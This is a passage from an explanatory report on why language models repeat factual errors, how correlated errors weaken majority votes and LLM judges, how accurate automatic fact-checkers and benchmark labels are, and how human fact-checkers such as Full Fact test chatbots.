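The study's estimate of how common repeated errors are is less reliable. They made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations in three models but 16% to 30% in the fourth, Dream. With a stricter test of whether two answers mean the same thing, the range across all four models fell to between 7% and 56%. The study's examples of repeated hallucinations also include a model saying three times that it could not determine a cathedral's religion, a response that graders of short answers would normally mark "not attempted".

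Changing the wording of a question is another way to look for inconsistency. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions while shuffling the options, reordering the worked examples or paraphrasing the question. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, the accuracy of Llama2-13B-Chat stayed within about half a percentage point of 35%, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. Gains and losses in correct answers mostly cancelled out, so the average accuracy did not show how often the answers changed.

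Ganesh and colleagues then tested four detectors, including one based on SelfCheckGPT. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the detectors' average scores showed a statistically significant difference between answers that were stable under rewording and answers that were not. The difference between right and wrong answers was significant in only 6 of 12. The researchers conclude that such techniques detect consistency, not correctness, which slightly overstates the result, since the two often go together. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular myths and misconceptions, none of the four detectors distinguished right from wrong answers. The experiments used basic detectors and models from 2021 to 2024, so the exact pattern may have changed.

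### Where repeated errors come from

Training text is one source of errors that repeat across samples, because a model learns to predict the text whether or not it is true. If nine out of ten pages about a device name the same wrong inventor, a model that reproduces those frequencies will give the wrong name about 90% of the time. Ten samples will then all give that name about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and more often at a lower temperature.

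Results from *Rethinking Hallucinations* fit this account. Most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same when the researchers changed the prompt, as expected of widely published myths. Errors on Med-HALT varied much more, which suggests guessing. The same question can also produce both kinds of error. In a case about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct consistently chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy, while the closely related Llama3-8B changed its answer when the options were reordered.

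A model can also give the same wrong answer each time it is sampled, even if no page contains the error. PopQA's questions about people's occupations all use the same wording, and Chauhan found that models sometimes answered "politician" every time for someone obscure. This is probably because "politician" is a common answer to such questions, not because a source contained the mistake.

Whether a wrong answer repeats depends on the model as well as the question. In *The Detectability Gap*, LLaDA named *Bleak House* three times as Dickens's unfinished last novel, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. On 181 of the 347 questions that both models got wrong, LLaDA repeated the same error while Dream's answers varied. Darshan and colleagues found no evidence that a subject's popularity explains which errors repeat, and leave the cause open.

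### Do the proposed remedies work?

Researchers have proposed looking inside the model for signs of error that its answers do not show. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) starts from the idea that a model learns a well-known fact from many contexts, so small disturbances barely affect it, whereas a memorised mistake has narrower support.

1. The model answers the question, and another program finds the main name in the answer.
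2. The method calculates the gradient, a list of numbers showing how changes to the model's last block of parameters would affect the probability of that name.
3. It adds a little random noise to the numerical form of the question and calculates the gradient again.
4. It multiplies the size of the original gradient by a measure of how far the gradient changed direction:

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

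Here g is the original gradient and g′ is the gradient with noise. If both point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and S is 0. A high S suggests an error.

Liew and colleagues tested the method on repeated errors by keeping only questions on which a model's five sampled answers largely agreed. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 for two small Llama models on three datasets. It beat the best of six rival methods in every case, but the margin ranged from 0.005 to 0.118. At an AUROC of 0.75, a wrong answer still looks at least as trustworthy as a right one in about a quarter of pairs.

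The method needs access to the model's parameters, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models. It also depends on finding a name in the answer. The researchers warn that it may flag true but rare facts, which a model may have memorised from a few pages. That would be a serious weakness in checking general knowledge, because users are least able to check rare facts themselves.

Darshan and colleagues found a partial way to detect repeated errors in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models that fill in a whole passage over many steps instead of writing one token after another. Using only one sample, a detector that followed how each answer formed had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on these errors. A fuller version for LLaDA caught 58% to 84% of them when allowed to flag up to 30% of right answers. Most leading models write token by token, so they have no comparable record of an answer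 forming for a detector to examine.

Retrieval supplies outside evidence instead. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, it turned many wrong answers into consistently right ones. It also made some consistent errors vary, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. Those answers were still unreliable, but repeated sampling is more likely to expose an error that varies.

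### How often do different models make the same mistake?

A second model is useful only when its errors differ from those of the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often each pair of models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
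|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Faulty reference answers could explain part of this pattern, because a grader using them would mark two accurate models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

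Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each company as a judge, grading other models against its answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

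Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how such overlap weakens a second opinion. Suppose one model accepts a share p of false claims and another accepts a share q. The share that both accept is

FA = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If p is 10%, q is 5% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they both accept about 2.5%, or five times as many.

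Choosing a model from another company may reduce the correlation without helping much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, mostly by training simple classifiers to extract a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The second model's accuracy can therefore matter more than who made it.

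When the researchers used the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. That figure is probably much higher than it would be for ordinary answers, because many of the test claims came in pairs of opposites, which probably made false claims much more common in the test.

Those opposite statements can also reveal shared errors without a reference answer. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share at least one error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and this check misses the error.

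### What shared errors do to a majority vote

If three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, a majority of them is right about 90% of the time. If they all give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single model.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the average vote when N equally accurate models have an average correlation of ρ. It implies that the N models are worth only

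N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth only about 2.2 votes.

In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user could not have known which answer to trust. The vote did worse than the best model both because the models shared errors and because it gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

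A vote among models cannot produce a right answer that none of them gives. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. No method of choosing among the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. With 67 models, β was near zero on multiple-choice questions but above zero on mathematics, code and science questions with free answers. This difference appeared even when the same science questions were asked with and without a list of options. When 67 models choose from a short list, at least one may well pick the right option by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a group of models look more knowledgeable than it is.

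Choosing a panel of models that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels selected for diversity with other equally capable panels. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the difference was about 0.2 per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 on that benchmark.

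### Humanity's First Exam

Today's leading models make some errors repeatedly and others only occasionally, even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the pictured coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every task six times without tools.

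The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would be right on all 16 tries at a family of questions, four at each of its four variants. The five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

The stricter score falls quickly. If a model is right on c of its six tries at a task, the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all right is

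C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. The family's score is the product for its four tasks. A model that fails one of its 24 tries in a family is right 96% of the time, but its score for that family is only 5/15, or 33%.

If failures were spread evenly, a model with 97% accuracy on every try would get all 16 right only about 60% of the time. The actual average of 85.8% is much higher, so the best models' errors must cluster on a small number of tasks. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model failed on all six tries, and half from tasks that it sometimes got right. Repeated sampling can help with tasks that a model sometimes gets right, but on tasks that it always fails, sampling helps only if the wrong answers differ from one another.

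The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail on simple questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. Most of the errors also had little to do with factual knowledge, since 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with one condition changed. Those errors are closer to the misconceptions that cause repeated factual errors.

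Different models also tended to fail on the same tasks. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. The 18 models failed 78 of their 108 tries at that variant, compared with 11 failures on the other three variants combined. A vote across all 108 tries could not have produced a majority for the right answer.

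## How accurate are the automatic checkers?

Automatic checkers can also be wrong about a claim. Evaluators measure how often by running a checker on claims that people have already labelled and comparing its verdicts with those labels. *OpenFactCheck* (2024), a framework for building and testing such systems, does this with four collections of labelled claims and answers. It compares only the final verdicts, so a low score doesn't show whether the checker went wrong in splitting the answer into claims, searching for evidence or judging the claims.

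Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 4% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The checker's recall is the share of false claims it catches, here 80%. Its precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 40 of 78, or 51%. (This is different from the factual precision of an answer.) The false-alarm rate is only 4%, but it applies to 950 true claims, so it produces 38 wrong flags, almost as many as the 40 correct ones.

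Accuracy hides this problem because a program that passed every claim would be right on 950, almost as many as the checker's 952. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.63 for the false claims here and 0.97 for the true ones. The average of the two, 0.80, is the macro F1.

These scores depend on how many of the test claims are false. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would catch 400 of the 500 and raise 20 false alarms. Its precision would be 95% and its macro F1 0.88. Many tests contain equal numbers of true and false claims, so a checker's flags look more reliable in these tests than they would be in ordinary use.

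### Factcheck-Bench and SAFE

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) tested checkers on 661 claims from 94 ChatGPT answers. Ten annotators, from master's students to professors, labelled the claims. Two worked on each answer separately and then discussed their differences, with a third joining if necessary. Labelling a 120-word answer by hand took about an hour and a half, so the researchers built a tool that split the answers and fetched evidence automatically. That evidence was enough to settle 439 claims. The annotators had to search further for the other 222, and 30 still remained undecided.

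About a fifth of the claims in the final test were false. These are some of the results on false claims.

| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Google search | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity.ai | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| A LLaMA model with web pages | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| The same model with Wikipedia only | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Flagging every claim | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

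The best checker, which the researchers built themselves, caught most of the false claims, but nearly half of its flags were false alarms. The test may have been unusually hard because of how the answers were chosen. More than half were selected because an automatic check had found support for less than 20% of their claims, which brings in true claims that are hard to confirm as well as false ones. The models are from 2023, so the scores are out of date.

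In 2024, SAFE's developers compared the checker, which searches Google several times per claim, with crowd workers who had labelled about 16,000 claims. SAFE and the workers agreed on 72% of them. The developers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76 and the workers right in 19.

If those 100 cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on about 7% of all the claims (24% of the 28% in dispute). It also made the same mistake as the crowd workers on an unknown number of other claims, since nobody rechecked the ones on which they agreed. The comparison was uneven because the workers had judged claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the wider web. A worker who correctly reported that Wikipedia did not support a claim could be marked wrong. SAFE improved on the workers' labels, but this doesn't show that it would beat careful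 people with the same access to evidence.

### Mistakes in the human labels

Human annotators miss some errors, and a checker that correctly flags one of these is marked wrong. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined news summaries that earlier annotators had compared with their source articles. A language model proposed possible errors, and the researchers decided which were real. Of 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had marked as consistent with the source, 128 contained at least one error. The researchers also dropped 181 summaries from the wider set because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real.

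In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Reading every example would have been slow, so they narrowed the search.

1. Four language models judged every example. The researchers kept the 40% on which at least one model disagreed with the human label.
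2. Three further judges, all versions of GPT-4o-mini with different instructions, assessed the dissenting model's reasoning. If all three approved, the example went to people, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers examined each of those and recorded whether the model's reasoning was right and whether any point was debatable.

The two annotators found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples, together about 16% of the set. In the remaining 68 cases the model was wrong. The annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples, so wrong labels were hard to distinguish from ambiguous ones.

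In one ambiguous example, a statement about "United" was checked against a document about the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United would accept the statement, but other readers might not. Other examples involved rounding, such as "1000" for 1000.3, or a full name when the document gave only part of it.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples raised every model's score and changed the order of some.

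| Checker | Macro F1 before | Rank before | Macro F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, had looked better than the much larger o1 largely because some examples were faulty or ambiguous. However, the cleaning examined only labels that general-purpose language models disputed, so it may have favoured such models. Seo and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the four models that found the problems out of the ranking, but other models may judge the examples similarly. On the ambiguous examples alone, o1's macro F1 was just 9.4, partly because an example could enter that group only if a similar model had contradicted its label.

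The researchers had filtered out unverifiable statements, which removed about 42% of the examples, and had balanced the labels, so the 16% is not an estimate for the original benchmarks. They also could not detect a wrong label if all four models accepted it.

The same study found that adding nine worked examples to the instructions raised GPT-4o's macro F1 from 83.3 to 87.3 and o1's from 85.4 to 88.7. With those examples, o1 scored more than 15 points higher than MiniCheck on CoverBench, whose claims require complex reasoning, so an average score can hide a checker's weakness on hard claims.

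### Finding wrong labels from many models' answers

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong labels using only the pattern of right and wrong answers. They used answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test judges or reward models (models that score answers during training), and the other three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics.

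Item response theory comes from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model with ability θ will match the reference answer as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. c is the chance that a very weak model matches the reference, and d is the chance that an extremely strong one does. Stronger models normally match the reference more often, but when the reference is wrong, they match it less often because they tend to find the right answer.

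Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fitted better. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% of those with a single best answer had wrong labels.

These percentages come from another model, GPT-5.4, which combined several strong models' judgments to decide which labels were wrong. A misconception common to strong models could therefore make a correct label look wrong, and the method would miss a wrong label if the models shared its mistake.

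The researchers read flagged questions by hand and found three main causes of the errors. Some benchmarks assign labels by a mechanical rule, such as whether a response has the right format. In one question about business etiquette in Japan, the preferred answer claims that women are expected to lead business meetings, while the rejected answer gives sound advice about hierarchy and punctuality. Newer benchmarks had copied other errors unchanged from older datasets. The rest came from questions with duplicate options or several defensible answers.

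Wrong labels can also raise the score of a model that has learned the benchmark. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the test data during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks.

### What Peerify's 90.3% measures

High agreement between automatic and human labels does not necessarily mean that a checker is accurate. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 claims, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a certain experiment, from reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences. Claims could be labelled supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. They report that automatic labels matched human ones on 271 of 300 claims, or 90.3%.

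The labels were only partly automatic. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every claim separately, and a person settled the 40% on which they disagreed. The 90.3% seems to describe the labels after the person's review. Neither model could have reached it alone on the full set of 800 claims. The person sided with GPT-5-mini on only 158 of the 320 disputed claims, so even if it was right on all 480 others, it could have labelled at most 638 correctly, or 80%. The maximum for Claude is 77%.

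When the researchers tested five models as checkers on the same 300 claims, none exceeded 38% accuracy. This figure is misleading because the checkers saw only the paper, while the models that labelled the claims had used the authors' replies to the reviewers. When the researchers had all 800 claims relabelled using the papers themselves, only 22% of the labels stayed the same.

A simpler part of the study measured false alarms on 500 claims taken from the papers themselves, all of which should count as supported. With its best search method, o4-mini accepted 90.4% of them. The researchers examined 150 errors by all five models. In 55% of these errors, the model had found the right passage but rejected the claim over a small detail, such as an exact count. In another 36%, the search had missed the passage. Because this test used only supported claims, it doesn't measure how many false claims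 a checker would catch.

### The FACTS judges

Cheng and colleagues tested the judges behind two parts of the FACTS leaderboard against human annotators. In FACTS Multimodal, models answer questions about images, and a judge looks for statements that contradict the image, common knowledge or a human-written list of facts. The judge's macro F1 was 78.2.

| Judge's verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
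|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 63.4% | 78.3% | 70.1 |
| No contradiction | 90.7% | 82.3% | 86.3 |

More than a third of the contradictions the judge reported were false alarms, and it missed more than a fifth of the real ones. These figures imply that the judge reported contradictions in about 35% of the test items, while people found them in about 28%.

FACTS Grounding v2 tests whether a long answer relies only on a supplied document. An answer fails if even one informative claim lacks support in the document. The researchers compared 13 combinations of judge and instructions on 320 answers and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges, both with new instructions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

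| Judge | Unsupported answers caught, of 68 | Good answers wrongly flagged, of 252 | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 56.9 |
| Passing every answer | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 44.1 |

Both chosen judges were less accurate than a program that passes every answer. Choosing by accuracy would still have been worse, because the most accurate judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught only 10 of the 68 unsupported answers. Macro F1 gives the rare unsupported answers as much weight as the supported ones, so it favoured judges that caught more of them.

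A judge's total can also be nearly correct even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 245 of the 320 answers, close to the 252 that people approved, but only because the 35 answers it wrongly passed roughly offset the 42 it wrongly failed. GPT-5 passed 205. The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores, which would give 70.3% for these answers, compared with 78.8% from people. The leaderboard can still rank models correctly if the judges' errors affect all models equally, but the validation doesn't test that.

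### When the judge already believes the claim

A checker that compares text with a source should reject anything the source does not support, even if it is true. LLM judges often accept unsupported information when it matches what they learned in training. In an example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, an article reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary calls the asteroid Ryugu. The name is correct but does not appear in the article.

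In one study, four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to list every inconsistency between a summary and its source. The best F1 score was 0.67. In a review of 150 missed errors from each model, the most common type for every model was a detail that was true but absent from the source.

Two further tests supported the explanation that the judges already treated these details as true. First, the researchers turned the missed details into questions and asked GPT-4o whether each answer was true, and it usually gave a probability near 1. Next, people replaced each true detail with a similar false one, for example by moving a protest from London to another British city. The source mentioned neither city, but the judge now detected 88.1% of the errors.

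The 88.1% probably overstates the effect somewhat. The judge had missed all the original details, so it might have caught some of them on a second try. Rerunning it on the original wording would have separated the effect of a second try from that of the false detail.

How much this weakness matters depends on the purpose of the check. Accepting "Ryugu" does no harm if the evaluator only wants to know whether the summary is true, but it inflates a score for faithfulness or citation support. The weakness could do more damage when the judge's background knowledge is wrong, since the judge might then accept a false claim that the source doesn't support. The experiment did not test that case.

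The judges also wrongly flagged summaries for leaving out information, although the instructions were to check only what a summary included. They missed fewer faulty summaries when the researchers asked them to list every inconsistency than when the researchers asked whether a summary contained any.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge may favour models from its own company, and it may favour its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured judges' preference for their own answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. Each of 11 judges compared its answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote which answer. The judges saw every pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.

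Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in 52% of all comparisons. Much of this preference was justified, since its answers were often better. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 73% of the time. More accurate models were generally better judges, but they were also more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Writing out more reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

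The judge may have favoured an answer because it contained the judge's own factual error, rather than because the judge had written it. A model that gets a fact wrong will probably favour the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. Kim and colleagues found that judges accepted other models' wrong answers that matched their own. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the judge the same wrong answer from another model. Under either explanation, a model is a poor judge of the facts it gets wrong.

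*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when the answers were short passages from a supplied text. It counted a case only if the model that wrote an answer accepted it and every other judge rejected it. This definition leaves out errors that several judges share.

How researchers measure the bias can also change the result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers and placed their own about 1.2 positions too high on average. One judge, Terra, gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition because it scored other models' answers even lower. The rankings reflect overall quality, not just factual accuracy, so they don't show how often a judge would accept its own false claim.

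### Recovering the true error rate

An evaluator who knows how often a checker errs can correct the total, even without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Let r be the true share of false claims, s the share of false claims that the checker catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The share of all claims that it flags is then

p = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = (p − f) / (s − f)

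*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for accuracy, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after a paper from 1978. In the example at the start of this section, the checker flags 7.8% of the claims, catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 4% of the true ones:

r = (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.05

This recovers the true error rate of 5%, whereas the raw flag rate is 7.8%. The evaluator has to estimate s and f from a sample that people have checked, which is hard to do precisely. A random sample of 200 claims would contain only about 10 false ones, too few for a good estimate of s. The checker might flag 8 of the 190 true claims, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%. At 2%, the formula gives an error rate of 7.4%, and at 8% it gives an impossible negative rate.

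When false claims are rare, auditing flagged and passed claims separately makes better use of people's time. Suppose a checker flags 78 of 1,000 claims, and people examine all 78 and a random 200 of the 922 that passed. They find 40 false claims among the flagged ones and 2 in the sample of passed ones. Since 2 in 200 is 1%, about 9 of the 922 passed claims are probably false, for a total of 49, or 4.9%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the passed claims. The sample is compatible with anything from 2 to about 30 false claims among the 922, so the overall error rate could be between about 4% and 7%.

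Another method, called PPI++, starts from the human result and uses the checker to adjust it. Suppose people find that 6% of a random sample of 200 claims are false, and the checker flags 9% of that sample but only 7.8% of the whole set. The sample probably contains more errors than usual, so the method lowers the estimate:

6% + λ × (7.8% − 9%)

The multiplier λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ at 1, the result is 4.8%.

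### When the correction fails

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined two situations in which corrected figures can be badly wrong. The first is a weak judge. The correction divides by s − f, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. J is 0.76 in the worked example but 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Grounding. An error of one percentage point in the measured flag rate therefore changes the corrected estimate by 1.3 points in the worked example and 3.1 points for Gemini. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes s is greater than f. A judge that barely meets this condition can still give useless estimates.

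The second is reusing s and f from one model's answers for another model, which an evaluator might do because human labels are expensive. Suppose both models get 5% of their claims wrong, but the second writes in a way that makes the checker flag 6% of its true claims instead of 4%. The checker would flag 9.7% of the second model's claims, and correcting that figure with the first model's s and f would give an error rate of 7.5%. The second model would appear to make 50% more errors than the first, even though they are equally accurate.

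Fiedler found such differences on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.09 for those from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for those from Qwen 2.5 7B. When Gemma 4 31B was the judge, J was 0.18 and 0.53. Using the same error rates for both models reversed one comparison, making the truly more accurate model appear less accurate, with an uncertainty range that excluded a tie. In a simulation with similar differences, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

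Uncorrected verdicts can also mislead. On the mathematics questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put one model 4.6 percentage points ahead of the other, when it was actually 0.3 points behind. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting it with its uncertainty. PPI++ performed better in the simulations, partly because it uses human labels for each model's own answers.

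Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people auditing the 1,000 claims wrongly marked 2% of the true ones as false, they would count 69 false claims instead of 50. Even a perfect correction would give an error rate of 6.9% instead of 5%, and a larger audit with the same rate of mistakes would make that wrong figure more precise.

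## What do people add when they check answers, and what do they miss?

The formulas that correct an automated checker's error rate assume that human verdicts are correct, so their accuracy depends on how well people check. Professional fact-checkers notice things that a comparison with search results can miss, such as a rule that has changed or a source that was meant as a joke. But they work slowly and can cover only a small share of chatbots' answers.

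### How a fact-checker works

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a typical error from a test of election answers. When asked what documents a Minnesota voter needs for an absentee ballot, chatbots frequently said that the ballot's witness must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. A fact-checker would check that claim in four steps.

1. **Trace the claim to a primary source**, meaning the place where the fact originates. Here that is Minnesota's election law, while a news article or voter guide only reports what the law says.
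2. **Read about the source elsewhere.** If the chatbot cites a voting-advice website, the fact-checker leaves the site to find out who runs it. This is called lateral reading, and the reason for it is that any website can describe itself as reliable.
3. **Check the date and place.** Minnesota changed the law in 2024, and any US citizen aged 18 or over can now be a witness. Other states have their own rules.
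4. **Record a verdict with reasons.** "Outdated: the law changed in 2024" is more useful than "false", because it explains why an old official leaflet may agree with the chatbot.

Writing down the reasons also lets other people find mistakes in the verdict. According to Full Fact's *Who we are*, anyone who makes serious claims in public, including fact-checkers, should be prepared to back those claims with evidence and correct their mistakes.

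Tracing a claim to its source can expose errors that careful reading would not. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had written the paper, which studied poems by two community groups about environmental change and neither measured memory nor contained that figure. The summary would have looked convincing to anyone else, partly because 27% is so precise. Illingworth now asks for the original source of every answer, which takes about two minutes. A claim about a single paper is easy to check, though, and one about a disputed policy can take much longer.

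### Full Fact's daily benchmark

In 2026 Full Fact's fact-checkers and data scientists began asking leading AI models the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover ten weeks. The team annotated several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple factual queries to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The team had prepared a benchmark answer to each question, and they judged the chatbots on five criteria.

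- **Factuality:** are the claims accurate, and does the answer represent the evidence correctly?
- **Transparency:** does the answer cite good sources, separate fact from opinion and acknowledge uncertainty?
- **Timeliness:** is the information current, and does the chatbot recognise when its knowledge may be old?
- **Consistency:** does the chatbot give materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings?
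- **Civic responsibility:** is the answer balanced on questions that matter to democracy, and does it avoid spreading misinformation?

A true answer can fail several of these. An accurate figure with no source is a failure of transparency, for example.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions, but less dramatic faults recurred. Some chatbots presented an old figure or policy as current, which matters most when it affects someone's rights or benefits. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between the UK's four nations. For example, voters must show ID at council elections in England but not in Scotland, so whether "you need ID to vote in council elections" is correct depends on where the reader lives. An automatic checker that finds an official page about England could easily mark that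 sentence as supported.

In a few cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one stopped giving a coherent answer. Repeating the questions daily makes such faults much easier to find. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on one day in ten, a single test has a 10% chance of catching it, whereas 70 daily tests have a more than 99.9% chance, provided the errors fall on random days. Repetition alone doesn't show why an answer changed. The company may have updated the model, the search results may have changed, or the software may have picked different words by chance.

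Full Fact's findings are about 22 questions that its staff chose, so they don't give an error rate for general knowledge. Seventy days of answers would come to 1,540 per chatbot, but they would still cover only 22 subjects. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) covers far more, with about 22,000 pairs of questions and answers generated automatically from gov.uk, the British government's website. The Open Data Institute reports that its researchers used the pairs to test 11 models for accuracy, length and how often they declined to answer, and warns that highly variable results undermine trust. However, the benchmark's reference answers inherit any mistakes on the gov.uk pages, and may miss rules that appear only on the websites of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish governments.

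### Journalists' verdicts on news answers

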